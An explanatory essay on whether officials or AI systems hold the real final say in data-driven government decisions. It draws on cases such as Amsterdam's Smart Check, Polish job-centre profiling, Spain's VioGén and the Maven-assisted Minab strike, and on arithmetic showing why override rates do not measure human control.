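# Whether humans or AI systems should have the final say in government decisions based on big data

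## What does it mean to have the final say in a decision based on data?

Government agencies decide millions of individual cases every year, and many of these decisions now involve computer systems that analyse large datasets. They include decisions about who gets a benefit, whom the tax office investigates, who stays in detention and what an air force strikes. In some cases the system only gives an official a number to consider, while in others it settles the case without an official opening the file. The *final say* is the power to settle the outcome of a case, including by departing from what a system recommends. People disagree about whether officials or systems should hold this power, and it can be hard to tell who already does.

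"Big data" is a loose term. In government it mostly refers to administrative records that agencies have linked (such as wages, addresses and earlier benefits), data from sensors such as cameras and satellites, and records of past cases and their outcomes. The past cases matter most for prediction, because a system can learn what a fraudulent claim looks like only from claims that someone has judged fraudulent.

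Governments have long used facts about people to make decisions. Owen Churches, a statistician in the South Australian government, wrote in the University of Queensland's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Government* (2021) that this data has grown in volume and detail, the programs that extract meaning from it have become more complex, and agencies have built those programs into the way they make decisions.

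### Rules, scores and language models

The word "AI" covers systems that pose different problems for an official who wants to overrule them. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, reviewed 91 highly cited papers on AI in government and found that 50 gave too little detail to identify the type of system they discussed. This section therefore distinguishes the main types first.

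In the simplest systems, people write the rules and the computer applies them. One Dutch municipal system, listed in the national Algorithm Register, uses fixed rules to check whether wage data reported by employers is complete and correct. It then either deducts the income from a person's welfare benefit automatically or refers the case to an employee. It does not use machine learning. People can read such rules, though there may be thousands of them, but the rules can still go wrong. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a rule refusing a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment looks neutral but may exclude women on maternity leave.

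Other systems learn their rules from past cases and produce a *risk score*, a number that estimates how likely an event is in a given case. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Its original model was a logistic regression, which used old child welfare cases to work out a weight for each fact in the record. To score a family, the program adds up the weighted facts and converts the sum into a probability. An auditor can read the weights and see which facts raise a score. Nobody can usefully do that with a large neural network, so an auditor has to run test cases and examine the results.

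An official can ask a language model to summarise a long file and draft the decision, so the model influences the case through prose instead of a number. Usually an outside company has trained the model for general use, and the agency cannot inspect how. The model will give reasons when asked, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that those reasons need not match what produced the answer. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on outside models to advise business owners, wrongly told users that employers could lawfully take part of their workers' tips. Agents, which are language models with access to other software, carry out a series of steps, so there may be no single output for an official to approve or reject.

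### One benefit claim from start to finish

Amsterdam built a scoring system called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, and tried it on real applicants in 2023. The city no longer uses it. The case is useful because the city published so much about it. The two main accounts are the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The Lighthouse journalists obtained the code and had the city run tests on its data for them.

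The system linked each claim form to the population register (address, housing situation) and to the income department's own files (assets, income, earlier benefits). The city had to choose which records to link, and settled on 15 data points, none of which recorded the applicant's sex or ethnic background.

The next step was the score, which came from a model the city had trained on its own past investigations. Someone had first decided what "worth investigating" meant and which old cases qualified. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The sample was also unusual, because more than half of the old cases carried the label, while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 percent of people.

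The city also had to decide what counted as fair treatment. Lighthouse Reports found that the original model flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 percent of Dutch ones, which looks like bias against foreigners. But among flagged applicants, the flag was wrong for 40 percent of the Dutch and 33 percent of the non-Dutch, which looks like bias against the Dutch. Calculation cannot determine which comparison matters. The city chose a third one, the share of each whole group that the system wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

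Someone also has to set the *threshold*, the score above which the system recommends an action. Amsterdam's was 0.56. With a higher threshold, fewer innocent people are investigated but more unlawful claims are missed, so whoever sets it is deciding how many innocent people to investigate in order to catch more unlawful claims. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the city had set it too low for the pilot.

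A score above 0.56 produced a recommendation to investigate the claim. An enforcement employee checked whether this was warranted. If it was, a second employee investigated and wrote an opinion. This employee could demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. A third employee, in the income department, granted, rejected or dismissed the claim.

An applicant who loses can object to the municipality and then go to court. The value of such appeals varies greatly between systems. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, grades them from 0 to 3. At 0, the appeal is missing or a formality. At 1, it exists but the claimant carries the burden and the cost. At 2, the agency suspends its sanctions during the review, and at 3, the state also bears the cost of its own errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026)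 notes that a small number of appeals is not evidence of good decisions, since people may not know the procedure or may fear that complaining will count against them.

Accounts of the pilot's results conflict. According to a summary on the research site openresearch.amsterdam, the city found in its evaluation that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, but could not determine whether it discriminated. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly rose and that they uncovered problems about as often as before. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

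### Five ways to divide a decision

Smart Check made recommendations, and people made the decisions. Agencies can also divide the work in other ways, which can be ordered by how much power they give the system, from least to most.

1. The system informs. It shows linked records or a score, and an official decides what to do with them.
2. The system recommends. It proposes an outcome, which takes effect only when an official adopts it.
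3. The system decides unless an official objects. The outcome takes effect by itself after an hour or a week if nobody stops it.
4. The system decides and an official reviews on appeal. Nobody in the agency looks at the case until the person affected complains.
5. The system decides and nobody in the agency may change the result. Only a court or a change in the law or in the system can help.

The first two put a *human in the loop*, so no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. The third puts a *human on the loop*, where the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. If the official is absent, a gate stays closed and no decision takes effect, whereas a switch leaves the system running and all its decisions take effect. This is a difference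 in kind, although the usual ten-step scales of automation treat the move from approval to veto as one more step.

Appeal fits neither term well. The reviewing official can undo a decision but is not monitoring anything, and the claimant has to spot the error. In the fifth arrangement, no human is in or on the loop. People still chose the records, the labels and the threshold, and legislatures, auditors and courts may continue to provide *institutional oversight*, but no official has any discretion (room to choose between outcomes) in an individual case.

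One agency can use several of these arrangements at once. Under Smart Check, an enforcement employee had to confirm the flag on a claim before any investigation began, so a human was in the loop. Unflagged claims went through ordinary processing by default, though an employee could still refer them for investigation, so for those claims the human was only on the loop. The city could truthfully state that no investigation started without a person's decision, even though the system determined by default which claims escaped a closer look.

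### Formal and effective final say

Whoever the law or procedure names as the decider has the *formal* final say in a decision. The *effective* final say belongs to the person or system that would have changed the outcome by judging differently.

Suppose an agency gives the same file to two similar groups of officials, and tells one group that an AI system recommends approval and the other that it recommends rejection. If the first group approves and the second rejects, the system in effect has the final say, even if the law gives it to the officials. If both groups reach the same result for reasons they found in the file, the officials have the final say. Real cases fall in between, and who has the final say can differ from one official to the next.

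The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision is in effect automated when an official accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias). Some officials feel unqualified to argue with a specialised system. Others fear the consequences of overruling it if it later turns out to have been right. European data protection law has its own tests for whether a human was meaningfully involved. EU guidance quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), does not count the involvement of people who apply automatic profiles "without any actual influence on the result".

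Requiring an official to approve every decision doesn't guarantee that the official controls it, because they may click "approve" without thinking. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person with a veto may provide better oversight than an official who approves decisions this way.

However, the frequency with which officials follow a tool does not alone show whether they defer to it. From 2017 the police in Durham, England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, and according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. They may have deferred to it, or they may have judged each suspect for themselves and mostly agreed with it.

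### Why the override rate does not measure control

An *override* is an official's decision that departs from the system's recommendation, and the *override rate* is the share of recommendations that officials override. Agencies like the rate because it is easy to collect. Dedyaev uses it to judge whether oversight in American welfare systems is real or nominal.

Suppose officials overturn 20 of a system's 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 2 percent. If the system was wrong in exactly those 20 cases, the officials caught every error and their control was perfect. But if the system was wrong in 150 cases and the officials picked their 20 at random, they would on average overturn 3 wrong recommendations and 17 right ones. If each case has only two possible outcomes, those 17 decisions would now be wrong too, and the agency would make 164 errors, compared with 150 if it had followed every recommendation.

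If a system makes *W* wrong recommendations and officials override *k* of its recommendations, *c* of which were wrong, then *W* + *k* − 2*c* of the final decisions will be wrong. Officials improve on the system only when more than half of their overrides are correct.

| 1,000 recommendations | System wrong | Overrides | Overrides that fix an error | Wrong outcomes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
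| Officials catch every error | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Officials override at random | 150 | 20 | 3 | 164 |
| Officials are always right but rarely act | 150 | 20 | 20 | 130 |
| Officials override often, at random | 150 | 300 | 45 | 360 |

The first three rows have the same override rate. The fourth has a rate of 30 percent, which might look like vigorous oversight, but it has the worst results. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* therefore recommends reviewing individual cases alongside any correction rate.

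The override rate also doesn't measure what would have happened in the 980 cases that officials left alone, which matters most for the effective final say. Those cases contained no errors in the first row, but in the second row officials let 147 errors through. An official who reads every file carefully and finds the system right each time has full control despite an override rate of zero.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, like watching a radar screen for aircraft. This means measuring how often officials step in when the output is wrong and how often they leave it alone when it is right. Both measurements require somebody to establish independently which outputs were wrong. Amsterdam did some of this before its pilot by having experts reinvestigate applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the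 applicants. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists the error detection rate separately from override frequency and suggests planting false outputs to see whether officials notice. Planted errors are a much better test than counting overrides, but they only show whether officials catch the kinds of error that the testers thought of.

The override rate has one good use, which is to calculate the minimum share of outcomes that are wrong after officials review them. If an audit shows that a system is wrong in 15 percent of cases and officials overturn 2 percent of its decisions, at least 13 percent of outcomes are wrong, even if every reversal was correct.

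### Two positions

Dedyaev sorts the literature on welfare algorithms into two traditions that barely overlap, and the debate over other government uses of data divides in a similar way.

On one view, data analysis improves human decisions by helping officials find people at risk earlier, save money and direct scarce attention to the cases that need it. Churches adds that data cannot produce a decision on its own, because people choose the question, the data and the computation and then interpret the result. Better decisions therefore depend on training and motivating those people properly. This position holds only if the analysis is more accurate than what officials would have done without it, and if officials who use it depart from it mostly when it is wrong.

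On the other view, data analysis takes decisions away from the government. A caseworker could once make an exception to a rule for a family in an unusual situation. Dedyaev observes that once the rule is in the software, exceptions require somebody to redesign the system. The officials who remain may lend legitimacy to decisions they did not make. This view holds only if outcomes follow the system even when it errs, and agencies find it hard to correct.

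The phrase "the government's hands" is ambiguous, because caseworkers and the elected government can gain or lose control separately. A ministry that writes its policy into code takes discretion away from thousands of caseworkers and may well end up with more control over what happens to claimants. If it instead buys a general-purpose model that a company trained elsewhere, both the ministry and the caseworkers may lose some control.

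The right position may also vary from one agency to another. Dedyaev compared six American systems and found that some agencies used predictive scores mainly to help people, while others used them mainly to police people. The difference lay largely in who bore the losses from mistakes. When Los Angeles County wrongly predicts that someone will become homeless, it spends money on help the person did not need. When an unemployment agency wrongly flags a claim as fraudulent, the claimant can lose the benefit and face a penalty.

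## How can officials lose the final say while formally keeping it?

An AI system's recommendation can become the decision in practice without any change in the law. The official still signs the letter and can reject the recommendation, but almost never does. Several ordinary features of office work cause this, and most agencies have more than one of them.

### How a recommendation becomes the decision

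As with Smart Check in Amsterdam, a score often determines which cases get a closer look. Suppose 300 of 10,000 benefit claims are unlawful, and the system flags 500 claims, of which 150 are unlawful. Even if investigators judge every flagged claim perfectly, they miss half of the unlawful claims because the system didn't flag them. The system therefore has the final say over the 9,500 claims that investigators don't review.

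When a case reaches an official, the recommended outcome is often already filled in. Accepting it takes one click, or none if it takes effect automatically. To change it, the official has to open the file, form a view and enter a different result. So an official who is undecided, or behind with the day's work, ends up accepting the recommendation.

*Between the Algorithm's Recommendation and the Individual's Will*, an article on personal autonomy, points out that organisations can also make it risky to depart from a recommendation by shifting the burden of justification onto whoever does so. An official who overrides the system has to give signed, written reasons, which can be held against them if the decision turns out badly. One who accepts the recommendation usually writes nothing and can say they followed procedure if it goes wrong.

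Some simple algebra shows how strong this effect can be. Take a case with two possible outcomes, and let *p* be the official's own estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. Let *B* be the blame for a mistaken override, *b* the blame for following a mistaken recommendation, and *c* the effort of writing up an override. Following the system costs the official *pb* on average, and overriding it costs (1 − *p*)*B* + *c*. An official who wants to stay out of trouble will therefore override only when

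*p* > (*B* + *c*) / (*B* + *b*).

If mistaken overrides and mistaken approvals bring equal blame, and overriding requires no paperwork, the official overrides whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings nine times as much blame as a mistaken approval, the official has to be more than 90 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong. If overriding also requires paperwork that is half as unpleasant as the blame for a mistaken approval, the threshold rises to 95 percent. An official who is 85 percent sure that the system is wrong will then approve its recommendation, although nobody has ordered them to obey it.

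Heavy caseloads make this worse. An official who has to close 60 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has seven and a half minutes for each, enough to read a summary but probably not to phone the claimant. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. On this account, officials rely on the system as a rational response to how their employer treats them, not out of carelessness.

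Managers can also monitor overrides. If the software logs them, a manager can easily see that one official departs from 10 percent of recommendations while colleagues depart from 2 percent. The manager could equally question officials who never override anything, but has little reason to when there is a backlog.

Over the years, officials may also lose the skills they need to disagree with the system. Those who no longer work cases out from scratch get less practice at judging them, and new recruits may never have had any. Spatola reports from his own research that people who got direct answers from a system relied on it more over time and then missed even obvious errors.

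### From the front desk to the design office

Political scientists studied the discretion of junior officials long before agencies had scoring systems. Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make public policy. The law is too general to settle every case, managers can't watch every encounter, and officials never have enough time or money to treat everybody as the rules intend. They therefore develop routines and shortcuts, which add up to the policy that citizens experience. So the judgment that computers displaced was often hurried and rough.

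Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, argued in 2002 that computers had moved the power to decide in two steps. In what they called a screen-level bureaucracy, an official still deals with the citizen but enters the facts into a program, whose forms and decision trees largely determine the outcome. In a system-level bureaucracy, the program handles ordinary cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff build it, manage it or answer questions from the public. Their examples were Dutch student grants and traffic fines.

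Bovens and Zouridis called the people who turn statutes into software "system-level bureaucrats". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, explain that this group worries legal scholars because statutes are rarely precise enough to program directly, so whoever writes the code has to choose an interpretation. That interpretation applies to everybody, whereas front-line officials interpret the law for one person at a time. This makes the programmers' work closer to that of a legislature, but without the political control.

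### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The computer's result was only advisory, and the clerk could change it.

The clerk conducted the interview at a computer. The questions sounded open, but according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, the answers were fixed, with 22 permitted replies to the question about the main obstacle to returning to work. According to GISWatch, the program gave each entry between 0 and 8 points and calculated a profile from the total. About 65 percent of people were in profile II, which gave them access to the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. Another 2 percent were in profile I and mostly got job placement. The remaining 33 percent, in profile III, did not have to look for work but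 had little access to programmes that might have helped them find it.

Clerks changed the computer's profile in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to a 2015 report by Jędrzej Niklas and two colleagues for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

The accuracy of the profiles probably does not explain why the clerks rarely changed them. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) examined the statistics behind the tool and found that the data about unemployed people was unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model. The designers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analyses.

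The clerks do not seem to have trusted the tool blindly either. In the government's own evaluation, cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. So clerks in many offices were leaving results in place even though their office thought little of the tool. The drawbacks of disagreeing with it might explain this, but blind trust in computers can't. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) also found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself, not only psychology, affected whether clerks in the Polish job centres could oversee the algorithm.

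Still, clerks may have had more influence than the low override rate suggests. They entered the answers and could have steered the profile by picking a different reply from the menu, which would not have counted as an override. They also kept some power after profiling, because there was far too little money for everyone in profile II and someone had to choose among those who qualified. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13 in 100 registered unemployed people received any such help. The computer had the most control over people in profile III, who were more likely than others to be single mothers, disabled or living in the countryside.

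### Spanish police and domestic violence

Spain's police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer answers questions about the case, and the program produces a risk level, giving more weight to facts that research has linked to repeat offences. For the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time. For the highest, their measures include giving her an alarm button.

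Officers using VioGén, Spain's system for forecasting gender violence, can raise the risk level by hand if they think the danger is greater. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that a 2014 study found they kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases. In *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, the auditing organisation Eticas took this to mean that the decision "is being left to an algorithm".

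As with the police tool in Durham, the figure alone does not show whether officers deferred to the system or agreed with it. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early stages, told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it and that it reduces bias in their judgments. Data on how often the unchanged scores were wrong would help answer this question. However, The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit of the algorithm.

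Blame probably works differently here than in a benefits office. An officer who raises a score unnecessarily wastes some police time, while one who leaves it too low may have to explain a death. The formula above implies that officers should raise scores on fairly weak suspicion, but they seldom did. Either they mostly agreed with the tool or something else held them back.

Overwork may be one way officials lose the final say. According to an Eticas text in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the risk score in 5 percent of cases, and less often when they feel overworked. Women are presumably in no less danger when the police are busy, so the drop suggests that some officers accept scores they would otherwise have questioned. It is better evidence of lost control than the 95 percent of cases in which officers don't raise the score, though Eticas warns that its sample of victims and lawyers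 was not representative.

In 2025 the interior ministry introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, which abolished the lowest category, "no appreciable risk", so every woman who reports violence is now rated at least low risk. Previously, officers had to notice for themselves when a case had been wrongly placed in that category. The ministry removed this type of error by redesigning the system instead of relying on officers to override it. The 95 percent figure is more than ten years older than VioGén 2 and may not apply to it.

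### Maven and the strike on Minab

The most extreme case of speed is the US war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help choose targets. The software combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can use it to list targets, rank them, and choose the unit and weapon for each strike by clicking on a screen. Since late 2024, the system has also included Claude, Anthropic's language model.

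People formally make the decision. Legal advisers review each target, and a three-star commander usually approves it, as a former senior defence official explained in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools could shorten processes from hours or even days to seconds.

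More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Reviewers could spend longer than that on each target, because they work in parallel and planners had compiled many of the targets before the war. If 50 teams had worked around the clock that day, each would have had 72 minutes per target, but the number of reviewers is not public. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that officials told Bloomberg that target-list work which once took hours had shrunk to minutes. Over the first 38 days, US forces hit about 13,000 targets, or one every four minutes.

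The sites they struck on the first day included the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but by 2017 it had its own walls and entrances. US databases still listed it as a military site. Torpey says an analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

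Accounts of the cause have shifted. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be to blame and called the strike "human error in wartime". In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg about bad intelligence, old satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. These accounts are compatible, because people had let the record go out of date and some Maven users then expected the software to flag stale or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that three sources told CNN officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

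Palantir says that there is no evidence its software was at fault and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, it added features that check for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed, and a person familiar with the work said they had already found some.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know exactly how the military had used Claude, but he thought the use had complied with the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objected that he could not know this without knowing how Claude was used. Even if Amodei is right, the principle concerns only the formal final say, so an officer who approved a target after a glance would have satisfied it.

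The Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility or said who approved the target or how long anyone looked at it. Claude's part is also unclear. The New York Times, in a report carried by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest, while The Next Web describes it as one of the tools that generate targets. Maven may not have changed the outcome. One former senior official told The Washington Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

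More time would have helped only if the reviewing officer had used it to look outside the material that the system supplied. An officer who spent an hour rereading the targeting database would still have found the site listed as a military facility, but the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

Haste can also impair human judgment without AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

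### Has discretion only moved within government?

Designers, analysts and the managers who set thresholds are often officials too. On this view, the discretion a clerk loses passes to another official, so the government as a whole loses none.

The Polish case supports this more strongly than Bovens and Zouridis would have predicted. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur compared the profiling algorithm with the law behind it and traced who had caused the discrepancies. They found that the choices came largely from the labour ministry and the employment services, not from the technical staff to whom Bovens and Zouridis expected power to pass. The ministry tried to use the software to take back control over whom job centre clerks helped. About 90 percent of unemployed people fell into one legal priority group or another, which left clerks free to choose among them, and the ministry could not give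 the clerks orders because job centres had belonged to local government since 2000.

This may even be an improvement. Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021) note in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* that discretion lets officials consider individual circumstances but can also lead them to treat people differently. It is hard to defend a system in which someone's chance of getting training depends on which clerk is on duty. Voters can also remove a government more easily than a clerk, and an auditor can check one published formula more easily than the private habits of thousands of officials.

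However, *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how the Polish reform replaced target groups defined by law with selection rules that unknown experts set and the authorities kept secret. Where the algorithm departed from the statute, the ministry had taken power from parliament as well as from the clerks. If an agency buys its system from a private supplier, the designers may not be officials.

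Designers now set the general rule, but they can't do everything a clerk did. If none of the 22 permitted answers describes what keeps a particular woman out of work, the designers have not considered her situation and the clerk has nowhere to enter it, so no one may be able to make an exception for her.

The Minab strike is a more serious problem for the argument, which assumes that when one official stops making a judgment, another takes over. Some Central Command staff thought Maven would catch outdated records, but Palantir says finding such flaws was not its responsibility. Central Command's own team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and Torpey reports that no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the launch. If these accounts are right, an official approved the strike even though no one who could have stopped it had checked whether the building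 was still military.

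## When do predictions from data beat the judgment of officials?

If the system judges cases better than officials did, it matters less that they have lost the effective final say. Psychologists began comparing experts with formulas long before agencies had scoring systems, and the results mostly favoured the formulas. Those results are still the main evidence for letting a system decide.

### Formulas against experts

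In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues. In the statistical method, someone enters the same facts into a formula and accepts the result. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole, and the experts predicted better in at most one of them.

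Many more comparisons followed. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* counted 136 and concluded that the formula was almost always at least as good as the expert. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. The formula was clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the expert was clearly better in only a few. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula if it costs less than an expert's time.

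Experts are good at gathering information but tend to combine it badly. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes how this works in criminal courts, where a judge and a program can both use recorded facts such as age and criminal history. The judge can also use unrecorded facts, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, but tiredness or the defendant's manner may also sway the decision. The program predicts better when these irrelevant influences reduce judges' accuracy more than the extra facts improve it.

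Meehl gave an example of when to ignore a formula. It predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does nearly every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should disregard the prediction. However, experts tend to see such exceptions too often, and most of the exceptions they make turn out to be mistakes.

The advantage also depends on how researchers run the test. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 people online to read short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would reoffend within two years. They were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) describes a repeat of this experiment with nearly the same result. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets, and the gap was especially wide when the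 researchers stopped telling participants after each answer whether it was right. Judges don't get such immediate feedback either, and may learn that someone they released has reoffended only months later, if at all.

A score can predict better than a judge and still be a fairly weak predictor. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools for pretrial decisions, whose AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random defendant who goes on to offend or miss court than to a random one who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5, and these tools put about three in ten such pairs in the wrong order. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the evidence comparing people with machines in this field mixed.

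### Noise

Officials who are right on average can still treat similar people very differently, a problem that Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein called *noise* in their 2021 book of that name. Noise is scatter in judgments, whereas bias is error in one direction. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Noise* gives the example of a judge whose rulings change with mood or the weather. Noise can also arise across a whole court. If one judge grants parole in 5 percent of cases and another in 95 percent of the same cases, each may be biased, and the court that assigns prisoners to them at random is noisy.

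If noise is the standard deviation of the errors, then

average squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose every official in one benefits office awards €10 too much. In another office, half award €10 too much and half €10 too little. The average squared error is 100 in both offices. An auditor who looks only at total spending will notice the errors in the first office but not in the second, where the overpayments and underpayments cancel out.

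Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argues for algorithms in government largely because they reduce noise. Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same facts, and a fixed formula avoids it by giving the same answer every time. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), he adds that algorithms can also reduce bias because they take no mental shortcuts, though he accepts that they can reproduce discrimination in their data. According to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), he would judge each use by whether its benefits exceed its costs.

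The argument for using predictions from data is strong for reducing noise, meaning inconsistency in officials' judgments, and weaker for reducing bias. A biased formula makes the same mistake in every office until somebody corrects it, while the opposite biases of different officials partly offset each other. Reducing noise also depends on consistent inputs. In the Polish job centres, for example, clerks could change a result by picking a different reply from the menu.

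### The New York bail study

The best-known modern evidence for algorithms is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 paper by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. It analysed about 555,000 arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. After each arrest, a judge decided whether the defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court.

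The researchers trained a program to predict a defendant's risk of missing court from the current charge, criminal record and age. The program used gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the ones before. They then simulated a court that jailed people in order of predicted risk, starting with the highest. It could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no more failures to appear. The main measure was missed court dates, though summaries often describe the results as changes in "crime".

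Judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein attributes this to "Current Offense Bias", the tendency of judges to give the current charge too much weight. Strict judges were also strict with defendants who were not dangerous. If they had been strict only with dangerous defendants, they could have prevented as much crime while jailing only 48.2 percent as many people.

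Researchers running these simulations had to overcome the *selective labels problem*. They can see whether a released defendant came back to court, but not whether a jailed one would have. Judges may have jailed people for good reasons that aren't in the data. A program trained only on released defendants could then badly underestimate the risk of releasing those who were jailed.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided having to guess whether jailed defendants would have missed court by comparing lenient with strict judges. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, and strict judges release 80, of whom 15 miss court. The program then picks ten of the lenient judges' 90 to jail. If seven of those ten had missed court, 80 people remain free and 11 of them miss court, four fewer than under the strict judges. All the outcomes are known because the program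 only jails people whom a judge released. The comparison is fair if both groups of judges see similar defendants, and New York's rota assigned cases more or less by chance.

The headline figures required more assumptions because the simulated court would also free some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers estimated how these people would have behaved from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. They then recalculated the results assuming that the jailed defendants were riskier than the released ones with similar records, and moderate differences in risk did not eliminate the gain.

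In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) argue that the study does not prove that algorithms make better judges. Few areas of law have a single measurable goal, and most American states tell judges to weigh several factors when they set bail. Some New York judges probably considered public safety even though the statute did not allow it, so a program that predicts only missed court dates would count some of their deliberate choices as mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues partly answered this objection by showing that their simulated court also reduced every category of crime they checked, including violent crime. But the simulation assumed that the court followed the algorithm's ranking every time, so it does not show how judges would use the scores in a real courtroom. Two of the researchers, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), later discussed an algorithm built for New York City.

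A related problem arises when the outcome is recorded but an earlier decision changed it. If social workers visit a family and their help works, the file shows that the child came to no harm. A model trained on such files may then rate similar families as low risk, and the agency could stop visiting the families that benefit from visits. Zhang and Coston (2026) explain in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* that analysts can fix this by training the model only on cases where the agency did not step in. That works only if the data includes everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, and if enough similar families went without a visit.

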